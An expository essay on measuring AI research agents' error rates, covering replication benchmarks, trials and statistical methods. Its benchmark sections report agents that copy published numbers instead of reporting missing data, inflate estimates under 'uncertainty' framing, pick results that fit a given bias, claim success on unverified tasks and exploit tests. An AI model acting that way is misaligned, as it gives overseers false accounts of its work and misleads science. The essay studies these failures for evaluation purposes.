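Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast some doubt on the role of publication. They built about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using theory, and kept those that would have looked significant in the same periods as 173 published predictors. After the original samples ended, the published predictors kept about 52% of their return and the selected ratios about 50%. Returns also declined at similar speeds in the two groups.

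If publication had caused most of the decline, the published predictors should have lost more than ratios a computer had generated blindly. The comparison is imperfect because many of those ratios captured the same themes as the published research, such as investment and share issues, so investors who traded on the published predictors could have weakened them too. But broader market changes could also have weakened both groups, so a decline after publication is not enough to show that publication caused it.

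Another part of the study gives stronger evidence that some effects were real and then faded. Chen and colleagues used data from 1963 to 1980 to find the 20 types of accounting ratio with the strongest results. From 1981 to 2004, the returns for these ratios did not decline on average. Flukes would not have kept their full strength for 24 years of new data. After 2004, the returns were typically 20–50% as large as before 1981. Researchers have attributed this decline to the internet and to investors learning from academic work, and either would mean that the original pattern was real.

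Newer data can count against the published explanation for an effect even when the effect persists. Some researchers had argued that their predictors earned a return because they exposed investors to risk. These predictors did worse after the original sample than the others did. A reward for risk should not disappear just because people learn about it, since they still dislike the risk. Chen and colleagues conclude that reviewers had either mistaken mispricing for risk or accepted sources of risk that weakened over time.

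According to *open science in finance*, Hou and coauthors (2020) could not replicate about 65% of 452 stock anomalies at conventional significance levels, partly because of data processing and the choice of sample period. An agent's mistake can also produce a false success. In Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher*, an agent tested nine published anomalies, and one seemed to survive until a check showed that the agent had constructed it incorrectly. None survived in the corrected analysis.

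Analysts outside finance can use the same approach by splitting the later data by date and looking for when the effect weakened. An effect that was absent from the first new year onwards was more likely a fluke, unless something relevant changed then. Data from the original period but a different place are often better, because they can show whether the effect existed at the time. Both tests need a lot of data, and splitting a short extension in two may leave neither part informative. They work best when an AI analyst can combine many similar studies, as the finance researchers did.

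### Fifty claims about language models

Claims about AI go out of date unusually fast. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They repeated each finding's set-up on every model and fitted a trend for each finding to show how the effect changed with release date.

A finding counted as expired if its fitted effect had fallen to a fifth of its original size or less by the end of September 2026. By this rule, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. Expired findings mostly described things that models used to do badly, such as counting letters or finding a fact in the middle of a long document. Findings about models' preferences and judgements tended to last longer. The finding that models favour their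 own output when acting as judges, for example, grew stronger.

One expired finding, from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, was that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in brief literature reviews did not exist. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely cited a nonexistent work.

A different system's behaviour in 2026 is almost no evidence about how often GPT-3.5 invented citations in 2023, so this does not refute Walters and Wilder. It does refute anyone who still cites their study to show that the latest models invent half of their references. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that an old result may remain the best evidence about the system it studied. One new release can make a ranking of models outdated, while a finding about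 how much students trust AI may stay useful for years.

Authors often encourage the confusion by making their claims too broad. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 article that reported doctoral students outperforming generative AI on certain exam questions, but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If a current model beats the students, the claim about generative AI in general is wrong, but the result for GPT-4o still holds. An AI analyst that recorded only "failed to replicate" would not show which of the two had failed.

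The original findings could still have been wrong. Testing that would require repeating the experiment on the original model, which is often no longer possible. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers.

This 2026 study found that in 41.6% of the papers, the provider had retired the model used or scheduled its retirement for a date within two years of the paper's publication. A few of the papers came out after the provider had already retired the model.

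Without the original model, the trend across later models is the next best evidence. If an effect is strong in the models from 2024 and declines steadily in later ones, it was probably real and developers gradually fixed the problem. If it is already absent from the oldest of the 20 models, the original finding may have been wrong, or developers may have fixed the problem earlier. The "weakened" group is the hardest to interpret. Replications in other fields often find effects about half the original size even when nothing has changed, so some of these 17 findings may have been exaggerated from the start.

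### Interpreting a match or a mismatch

When wider coverage adds more new data than the original study had, the new data can dominate the pooled estimate. Suppose a study of ten regions finds an effect of 3.0, and an AI analyst adds 40 regions where the effect is zero. If every region carries equal weight, the pooled estimate is 0.6. The effect may be real but confined to the first ten regions, so the lower estimate does not show that the original study exaggerated its result fivefold. Reporting the old and new regions separately would reveal this possibility, and data from the first ten in other years could help test it.

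The table lists the most likely interpretations for each kind of new data, assuming the AI analyst did the analysis correctly. A mismatch could always come from the analyst's error, so the last column lists the check that would best narrow down the cause.

| New data | What a match suggests | What a mismatch suggests | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | The pattern has lasted, if it appears in the new years alone. A lasting confounder would produce the same match. | The original was a fluke, the effect faded, or a variable changed its meaning, as it did when California began mailing ballots to everyone. | Estimate the new years separately and find out when the effect weakened. |
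| Wider coverage | The pattern extends beyond the original places or groups, if it appears in the added ones alone. | The effect is local, or the original was a fluke. | Report the old and new places separately. |
| Revised data | The result does not depend on errors that the provider has since corrected. It could still be a fluke, because most of the data are the same. | Errors in the old data produced the result, or the claim concerns what people knew at the time and needs the first-release figures. | Run the authors' code on both vintages. |
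| Substitute measure | The result is not peculiar to one measure, provided that the two measures have different flaws. | The substitute is noisier or measures something else, or the original measure was faulty. | Compare the two measures on cases where both are available. |

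## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can find out how often an AI analyst causes a mismatch by setting tasks whose answers they already know. They might run a paper's code themselves before giving it to the analyst, or break working code on purpose. If the analyst then gets a different answer, the mistake is almost certainly its own.

### A trial with 103 teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of this kind, which the journal PNAS accepted under the title *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Of these teams, 33 worked without AI, 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked, and 35 had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams promised not to read the article, code or data themselves. They uploaded the files to ChatGPT and followed its guidance.

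Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose two further checks. The organisers had already reproduced the chosen results with only minor changes, such as new file paths. The human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%.

The 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do alone. The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and its rules made the task harder. The studies used Stata and R, but the AI-led teams had to try ChatGPT's built-in Python tool first. If that failed, they could run code on their own computers, but only code that ChatGPT had given them.

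Newer systems do far better at rerunning code. Xu and Yang's system fully reproduced 94% of the political science papers with available data. Scores are much lower when an agent has to build the analysis itself. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and software on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best combination earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks, and 71 tasks were not fully reproduced by any of the ten.

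The trial's results on coding errors are harder to update, because the newer tests did not ask agents to look for mistakes in the original work. Human-only teams found an average of 1.70 major errors, which are errors that could affect the study's claims. AI-assisted teams found 0.74 and AI-led teams 0.23. People with an assistant may have read the code less closely. But the number of errors found varied widely between teams, the human-only teams that used Stata did much of the best work, and AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, though that difference could be due to chance.

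Every event included studies with errors that the organisers had found earlier and kept secret. On average, teams missed about 85% of these errors. The trial's estimates imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78% and AI-led teams 93%. So a check that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that a paper has no errors, even when humans do it. The AI-led teams' main problem was missing real errors, since they did not report significantly more false ones than the other teams.

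### Ten impossible tasks

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested newer agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, their collection of 221 tasks from 54 papers. They ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. A typical task asks for a coefficient to three decimals, or for the item with the highest value in a figure.

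Ten of the tasks are impossible because the necessary data are missing, so the right answer is "No Data". For example, one paper studied cheating on surveys in Germany and the United States, but its public files contain only the German sample. An agent asked what share of the Americans cheated should therefore answer "No Data".

Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers and Codex for 35.8%. Codex often failed to get old code running and gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks. It scored only 47.2% with the prompt that Claude Code received, so the researchers added advice on fixing broken code, which raised its score to 62.1%.

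Alizadeh and colleagues checked whether the agents were just remembering published results. They blocked web searches and removed titles, authors' names and other clues from the files. Claude Code could then identify the title, authors, journal and year of only 11% of the papers, and Codex could not do so for any. Neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended.

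Agents seem to score lower when identifying details are removed. On the social science part of CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that leaves titles and authors visible, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100%. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed the identifying details, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%. The agents may have been recalling or looking up some of the answers. The editing may also have made some packages harder to run, since Codex went from completing every task to failing on 16.7% of them.

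The researchers then repeated their own test after giving the agents the original paper, and again after adding an instruction that nudged the agents towards the paper's results.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all 221 tasks | Claude Code, 10 impossible tasks | Codex, all 221 tasks | Codex, 10 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
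| Code, data, paper and nudge | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Supplying the paper raised both agents' overall scores. But Claude Code now gave wrong answers to more than a third of the impossible questions, usually by taking a number from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing.

Only the impossible tasks could reveal copying, because on every other task the published number is the right answer and an agent that copies it scores as well as one that computes it. Claude Code's accuracy on the 211 possible tasks rose from about 93% to 96% when it had the paper, and some of that gain may also have come from copying. An analyst that reported success regardless of the data could score over 95% on this benchmark, because only ten of the 221 tasks are impossible.

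Missing data are much more common outside the benchmark. About a third of the papers in Xu and Yang's sample lacked usable data. Suppose an AI analyst checks one result from each of 100 papers, a third of which lack the data, and behaves as Claude Code did when it had the paper. It will report about 64 correct results and about 12 baseless ones, so roughly one in six of its apparent successes will be false.

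That estimate is rough, because it comes from ten tasks with three attempts at each. It could easily be too optimistic, since the impossible questions included an instruction to answer "No Data" if the data were missing. A journal editor who asks an agent to "reproduce Table 2" might not mention that data could be missing.

Other projects have found worse cases of false success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, though checks could verify none. Its claims matched the checks only after the researchers built verification steps into the system. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites work in which agents exploited the tests when researchers made the tasks impossible.

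### Finding what the user expects

The nudge in SocSci-Repro-Bench sounded like good scientific practice. It mentioned reporting uncertainty transparently, then instructed the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the paper's.

Comparing the last two rows of the table isolates the effect of the nudge, because the nudged agents also had the paper. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell from 90% to 60%, while Claude Code's rose from 63% to 70%. The nudge therefore seems to have misled Codex, while access to the paper alone is enough to explain Claude Code's errors. The nudge also included a statement that the agents had answered the same questions before, which may have suggested that every question had an answer. But the nudge made Codex more persistent, and the share of tasks on which Codex gave up fell to 0.5%.

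The wording of such a request matters. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues on four published studies that had found little or no effect. Two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the researchers presented the same search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried one specification after another and inflated their estimates.

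An agent's conclusion can also change while its estimates stay nearly the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code and Codex tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code concluded that it does in two of 20 runs. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it did so in 18 of 20, although its regression estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number of runs reaching that conclusion rose only from three to five.

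Claude Code rarely lowered its standards openly. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions cited a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant, but only two of 20 did under the new instructions. This is a practical reason to have someone else set the match criterion before the agent starts.

Bias can also affect which analyses an agent tries. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some agents that they held pro-immigration views and others that they held anti-immigration views. They gave all the agents the same survey data and told them to analyse it rigorously. In each of ten rounds, each agent tried ten specifications and looked at the results. It then chose one of the 100 to report.

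The two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. Choosing a single specification widened the gap further. On average, the final estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of support for welfare for each one-point increase in the immigrant share of the population.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare, which made the right answer zero. The groups still differed by 0.8 points because the agents found what they expected.

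A reader would have trouble spotting this in the finished work. Across this question and three others, 86% of the agents' analyses of real data passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts also reviewed 40 of them, and 78% of those passed by majority vote. Each analysis could be defensible on its own, so the reviewers would have needed to see the other 99 to notice the problem.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, by contrast, telling agents that they held an anti-immigration belief did not noticeably change their estimates. That project used different models and averaged all the estimates an agent produced. Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick one, which gives bias more opportunity to affect the result.

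Asking an agent to be sceptical isn't a safe remedy. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of invented results and collected 480 reports on them. With neutral instructions, the model misread the results in only one of 120 reports. When told to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, it wrongly cast doubt on a clear, genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports. The model may have just been following instructions, but a reader who saw only the report would still have been misled about the finding.

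The model also had trouble with a study that was too small to settle its question. When instructed to look for support, it overstated what the study showed in all 30 reports. Surprisingly, it usually described the result as a credible finding of *no* effect, although the study could not rule one out. An AI analyst that treats a small, inconclusive replication this way would report a failure to replicate that the data do not establish.

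Some agents defend a negative conclusion without any such instruction. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one that declared a hypothesis refuted because no method exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had simulated. The agent admitted that its simulated data might be harder than real data, then dismissed that possibility with arguments that did not address it. Accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier, easier version of the simulation.

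The AI judges that score these tests can have similar biases. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges each confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly. One judge, which had also seen a false warning supposedly from an expert, still failed the agent.

### Faults planted in working code

Researchers can plant faults in code to measure which kinds of problem an AI analyst can fix. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) damaged copies of working R code from five studies to create 130 test cases. The simplest had wrong file paths, missing packages or typing mistakes. Harder ones lacked variables or short pieces of code, and the hardest lacked whole functions or blocks of the analysis. Many cases combined several faults. A repair counted only if the code ran and its output matched the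 original.

The researchers compared two ways of using a language model. In the prompt-based method, a program sent the model the broken script and its error messages, ran the model's reply, and repeated this up to five times. In the agent-based method, the model could open files, edit them and rerun the code itself for up to 20 minutes. The table shows how often each method succeeded when both used Qwen3-Coder and the prompts included the paper and all the supporting scripts.

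| Type of fault | Prompt-based | OpenCode agent | Claude Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, packages and typing mistakes | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Missing variables or short pieces of code | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing functions or blocks of analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The model was the same throughout, so the gains must come from how the software let it work. Some may come from having more attempts, since 20 minutes allows many more than five. Across all the models and prompts that Shah and colleagues tested, the prompt-based method succeeded in 31–79% of cases. More context helped most when parts of the analysis were missing, where GPT-4o's success rate rose from 43% with only the script and error log to 71% with the paper, supporting scripts and fuller instructions.

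The correct outputs were stored in the same container as the agents, so the agents could have read them. Shah and colleagues inspected the logs and found that no agent had done so before finishing its repair, but they plan to keep the outputs and agents separate in future.

These faults are also easier to notice than many real ones, because they stop the code from working. The errors in Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' trial included badly merged datasets and wrongly defined variables, which can leave the code running and producing plausible numbers. Good scores on the repair test therefore don't show that an agent would notice such errors. A harder test would plant faults that don't stop the code, such as counting some people twice, and include undamaged copies to measure false alarms. Shah and colleagues have not yet analysed the repairs that ran but gave wrong results, which would be the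 most useful failures to study.

Researchers can also find the cause of errors by changing how much information the agent receives. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* did this with 72 published coefficients. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% of them and Codex for 78%, but they almost never matched the exact figures. Given the original code, both matched every figure. The errors they made without the code came mainly from choices the original paper had not described, such as how to treat a value that marks income as missing. Kohler and colleagues similarly found that vague papers caused more errors than the agents did.

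### Studies without an answer key

Researchers who want a clear right answer have to leave out many of the cases in which judgement matters most. Alizadeh and colleagues dropped one task because the original code gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 in three runs. That was sensible for scoring agents, but an analyst checking a real paper would have to decide whether such differences matter.

The answer key can also be wrong. One of the 72 published coefficients has two stars for significance when its test statistic justifies only one, so an agent that calculated everything correctly would disagree with the paper. Other keys depend on a choice of method. *Fisher-R1* (2026) scores agents' hypothesis tests against a reference analysis of real scientific data, and finds that the agents make subtle errors even on well-defined questions. But if two methods are defensible, a key based on one may count the other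 as a mistake.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents' success at writing software does not carry over to empirical research. A programmer can often test directly whether a program does its job. A data analyst can try many models on one noisy dataset and get significant results from several, but can't tell from the dataset alone which model describes the world correctly. This objection applies more to judging a finding than to rerunning code, where the new output can be checked directly against the published one.

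Shuffling the data, as Miao and colleagues did, is a good way to give a messy study a known answer. The data keep their odd distributions and gaps, but the true effect is zero. An experimenter could also add an effect of known size and see whether the agent recovers it. But shuffling also breaks the link between the confounders and the supposed cause. In the example of the bus fares and the hospital, a shuffled dataset would show whether an agent finds effects in noise, but not whether it would attribute the hospital's effect to the fare cut.

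Balani and Panda included a confounded result, and their model interpreted it correctly in all 120 reports, whatever its instructions. But the summary given to the model already showed that the apparent effect had failed a check for the confounder. When Claude Code extended the study of voting by mail, its data contained no similar indication that California's law had changed.

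## How to measure an AI analyst's error rate

Benchmarks measure how often an AI analyst makes errors on tasks chosen because they have clear answers. Anyone who wants to rely on the analyst for other work has to measure its errors on that work. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one, so the first step is to define both.

### Choosing the unit

An AI analyst's error rate can be measured per number, statement, analysis or conclusion. A number is a single reported figure, such as a coefficient. A statement is a checkable sentence. An analysis is all the work from the raw data to a result, and a conclusion is the answer to the user's question.

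An analyst can have a low error rate per step and a high error rate per analysis. Suppose an analysis takes 20 steps and the analyst gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so nearly two-thirds of its analyses contain an error. For 95% of its analyses to be free of error, the analyst would need to get about 99.7% of the steps right.

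In practice, errors tend to cluster, because one badly built dataset can spoil every later step. If each analysis were either entirely right or entirely wrong, 95% accuracy per step would mean that 95% of analyses were right. The true share of correct analyses is probably between 36% and 95%, but we can't calculate it from the accuracy per step alone. It is safer to check complete analyses and count how many have no errors.

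Kosmos is an AI system that explores a dataset for up to 12 hours and writes reports on what it finds. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from these reports, and 79.4% were accurate. But each discovery in a typical report contains about 25 claims. If each claim has a 79.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, a discovery will contain about five wrong claims on average, and only about one discovery in 300 will contain none.

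The failure rate for whole papers also depends on the share of claims that must be reproduced for a paper to pass. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an audit in which agents tried to reproduce 92 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and at least 80% in eight of those. The article reports that the other 58 papers, or 63%, could not be reproduced, which makes 40% the pass mark. With a pass mark of 80%, the failure rate would be 91%.

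Errors can also share a cause. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026 because a single wrong sign had carried over into two dependent proofs. Someone deciding whether to trust a paper needs the number of faulty papers, which is three here, while someone trying to improve the system needs the number of separate mistakes, which is one.

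### Types of error and how much they matter

An analyst can go wrong at several stages, and different checks catch different mistakes. The table uses the example of the town that cut its bus fares just as a hospital opened by the terminus.

| Type of error | Example | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The analyst downloads bus trips for the whole region, not the town | Collect the data separately |
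| Wrong code | The program counts each transfer as two trips | Read the code or write it again |
| Wrong method | The analyst compares a July before the cut with a December after it | Ask a specialist which comparison suits the claim |
| Wrong interpretation | The analyst credits the fare cut with the hospital's effect | Ask someone who knows the town |
| Overstated reporting | The analyst tries 40 models and reports only the most striking one | Compare the report with the full log |

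An early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Assigning each error to the stage where it began ensures that it counts only once.

Error rates can differ widely between types of error. For *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), Schmidgall, Ahmad and colleagues let 936 agents in 35 laboratories write studies for twelve weeks, mostly about small language models. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) reports that agents that audited headline findings against the saved output files could reproduce every claim they tested. But of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. A combined error rate would hide that these agents copied numbers reliably but often misinterpreted them.

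Kosmos had a similar weakness. The scientists found that 85.5% of its statements about data analysis were accurate, as were 82.1% of its statements about the literature, but only 57.9% of its interpretations. The last figure overstates how reliable the interpretations are, because the scientists judged each one on the assumption that the results behind it were correct. If an interpretation rests on one data statement, and the two kinds of error are independent, both will be right only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.49).

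An error's severity should depend on its effect on the conclusion. A simple scale has four grades: the error changes nothing that matters, it changes a number but not the conclusion, it changes the size or certainty of the conclusion enough to affect a decision, or it removes the support for the conclusion. In the extension of the voting-by-mail study, the wrong date for Imperial County affected one of 58 counties. Using the old definition of the policy after California's law had changed was far more serious, because it made the data seem to rule out effects that they did not actually rule out.

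Error counts mean little without severity grades. 程 also describes a GPT-5-based checker that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of the AI papers it examined, but only 24% of the papers from one conference and 31% from another had an error that might affect how readers interpret the results. In mathematics, Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples in 656 papers. The search turned up something in 64% of them, but a central claim needed reworking in only 6%.

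The analyst should not be the only one to grade severity. In the 936-agent project, a guest editor turned 276 criticisms by AI referees into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The labels were informative, but anyone who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed about a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion.

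### Agreement with the published result

Counting how often an AI analyst gets the published answer is the easiest way to score it, but this assumes the published answer is correct. Human teams reproduced most of the claims in 110 economics and political science articles, but they also found substantive coding errors in 26 of them, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science.

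Suppose that 24 of 100 papers contain a coding error that changes the main estimate. If analysts are scored on how often they match the published estimates, one that repeats every mistake will score 100%, and one that does every calculation correctly will score 76%. The gap would be smaller in reality because many coding errors barely change the main estimate, but the worse analyst would still score higher.

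Agreement is a reasonable standard for a rerun, which tests whether the authors' code produces the printed numbers. For other replication attempts, it is better to have someone settle each disagreement. Checking a random sample of the agreements also helps, because an error shared by the paper and the analyst will not show up as a disagreement.

### Three better reference standards

In a blind expert rebuild, a specialist answers the same question from the same data without seeing the AI analyst's work. Mitchener and colleagues came close to this with Kosmos. Scientists tried to reproduce each data statement from the dataset with their own code, without seeing Kosmos's. One statement reported a very strong correlation between two measurements in mouse brains. The scientist who checked it found only a weak correlation that was not significant, and traced the difference to values that Kosmos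 had apparently mixed up between mice, an error that a reader of the report could hardly have noticed.

The scientists read each statement before testing it, so they were not fully blind. Knowing the expected answer can influence an analyst's choices, so it would be better for the expert to record a result before comparing. Experts also make mistakes. If the AI analyst errs in 10% of cases and the expert in 5%, and they never make the same mistake, they will disagree in about 14.5% of cases. Counting all of these as AI errors would overstate the AI's error rate by nearly half. A third person should settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the AI.

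Planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong. They are also easy to make, so a test can include hundreds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the best AI checkers went from detecting about 30% of known errors in economics papers to 99% in around 18 months. But detection fell when a paper contained several errors, as real papers often do. The model that reached 99% was also not the one whose false alarms an expert assessed, so the two results describe different systems. The main limitation of planted errors is that people can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

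The original authors can judge whether an analyst has answered the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could not have looked up or memorised the findings, because neither paper had been published. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

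These rulings concern the agents' conclusions, and checks on individual numbers could easily have missed the flaws in them. The agents did all the engineering without human help and supplied code to reproduce every result. But one agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. The author who reviewed its work called that conclusion "a huge leap".

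The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and released the reviews and other materials so that other experts could judge. Two papers are also a very small sample. Agents that succeeded at half of all such projects would still fail both of these a quarter of the time. However, a further run on one of the questions with a different model failed in much the same way.

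When an AI's replication disagrees with a published paper, the original authors have a reason to side with the paper, so their judgment is most convincing when they side with the AI. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026), a mathematician describes asking ChatGPT to check a paper he had co-written. ChatGPT found a mistake in the proof of a theorem, and he confirmed it. An author who insists that the AI is wrong may well be right, but an independent expert should also review the disagreement.

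A second AI is an inexpensive reference standard, but it can miss errors that come from assumptions it shares with the analyst. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a protein design team that gave one agent the job of reviewing the others, which helped but did not guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions. An AI reviewer is more trustworthy if it runs the code and reports something a person can verify, such as a row that the program counts twice.

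### Random samples and margins of error

The outputs to check should be chosen at random. Picking the most interesting results, or the ones the expert already knows about, can bias the measured error rate in either direction. The sample should come from everything the analyst produced, including failed runs. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

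Small samples leave a wide margin of error. Suppose an expert checks 30 results and finds one mistake, as happened with the county dates in the voting-by-mail study. The estimated error rate is 3.3%. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a range from −3% to 10%, which is impossible at the lower end. The Wilson interval works better for rare errors:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

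Here *p* is the observed error rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With one error in 30 cases, the interval is (0.0974 ± 0.0907) / 1.128, or roughly 0.6% to 17%. The result is therefore compatible with a true error rate of one in 150 or one in six. With no errors in 30 cases, the upper limit would still be 11%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 380 cases without an error.

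The table applies the same formula to Kosmos. The counts follow from the published percentages and the total of 102.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The interpretations were probably less accurate than the data statements, but with only 19 of them it is hard to say by how much.

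Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 102 statements came from three reports. Statements in one report share a dataset and often a line of reasoning, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If each report supplied 34 statements and the correlation between statements within a report was only 0.1, the formula for the effective number of independent opinions would give 102 / (1 + 33 × 0.1), or about 24 independent statements. The interval for all statements would then be about 60% to 91%. Checking ten statements from each of ten reports would have been more informative than checking 34 from each of three.

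The same problem arises when a few systems produce many papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports an assessment of 135 papers produced by nine AI agents. Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The overall failure rate of 84% is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent's rate, and a tenth agent's rate could be very different.

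### When most of the flags are wrong

If the AI analyst's job is to find errors in other people's papers, it can fail by missing real errors or by flagging sound work. Suppose that 5% of papers contain a serious error, and that the analyst flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 papers:

- 50 have a serious error, and the analyst flags 40 of them
- 950 are sound, and the analyst flags 95 of them

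Of the 135 flags, 40 (about 30%) are correct, so a flagged paper probably has no serious error. A reader who sees that the analyst "detects 80% of serious errors" could easily assume the opposite.

Even if the analyst caught all 50 errors, only 34% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 40 but its false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 2%, 68% would be right. When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate affects the share of correct flags more than the detection rate does, but developers often advertise only the detection rate. The analyst in this example is still useful for deciding which papers to check, because only ten of the 865 papers it does not flag have a serious error.

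The number of flags can also give an estimate of how many papers really have errors:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the formula gives (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%, which is the correct share. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Assuming a rate of 8% instead of 10% would raise the estimate to 7.6%, and assuming 12% would lower it to 2.2%. A project that hasn't measured its false-alarm rate carefully can't reliably estimate how many papers are wrong.

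One such project drew attention in November 2026 by claiming to have found 872 major errors in 659 astrophysics papers with Claude Opus 5.5. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of them. The first supposed error on the list was a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The project had also advertised an audit of 50,000 papers, but most got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism.

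Torrey chose papers he already knew, so his verdicts show that the list contains false alarms but not how many there are. Having experts judge a random sample of 100 of the 872 would give a fairly good estimate. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers, and all five mistakes it flagged were real. But with only five flags, the confidence interval for the share that are real runs from 57% to 100%, and the flags alone don't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

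To estimate both kinds of failure, an expert has to check some unflagged papers as well as flagged ones. Suppose the expert checks 50 of the 135 flagged papers and confirms 15, then checks 150 of the 865 unflagged papers and finds two serious errors. Scaled to all 1,000 papers, these rates imply about 40 real errors among the flagged papers and 12 among the rest, so the analyst detected about 78% of them. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only two missed errors. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 150 runs from 0.4% to 4.7%, which alone would put the detection rate anywhere from 50% to 93%.

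Letting the checker run the code may reduce false alarms. In the 936-agent project, AI referees that saw only the text of a paper caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An objection was only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, so objections were almost no evidence that a draft was broken. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees apparently reacted to the disclosure.

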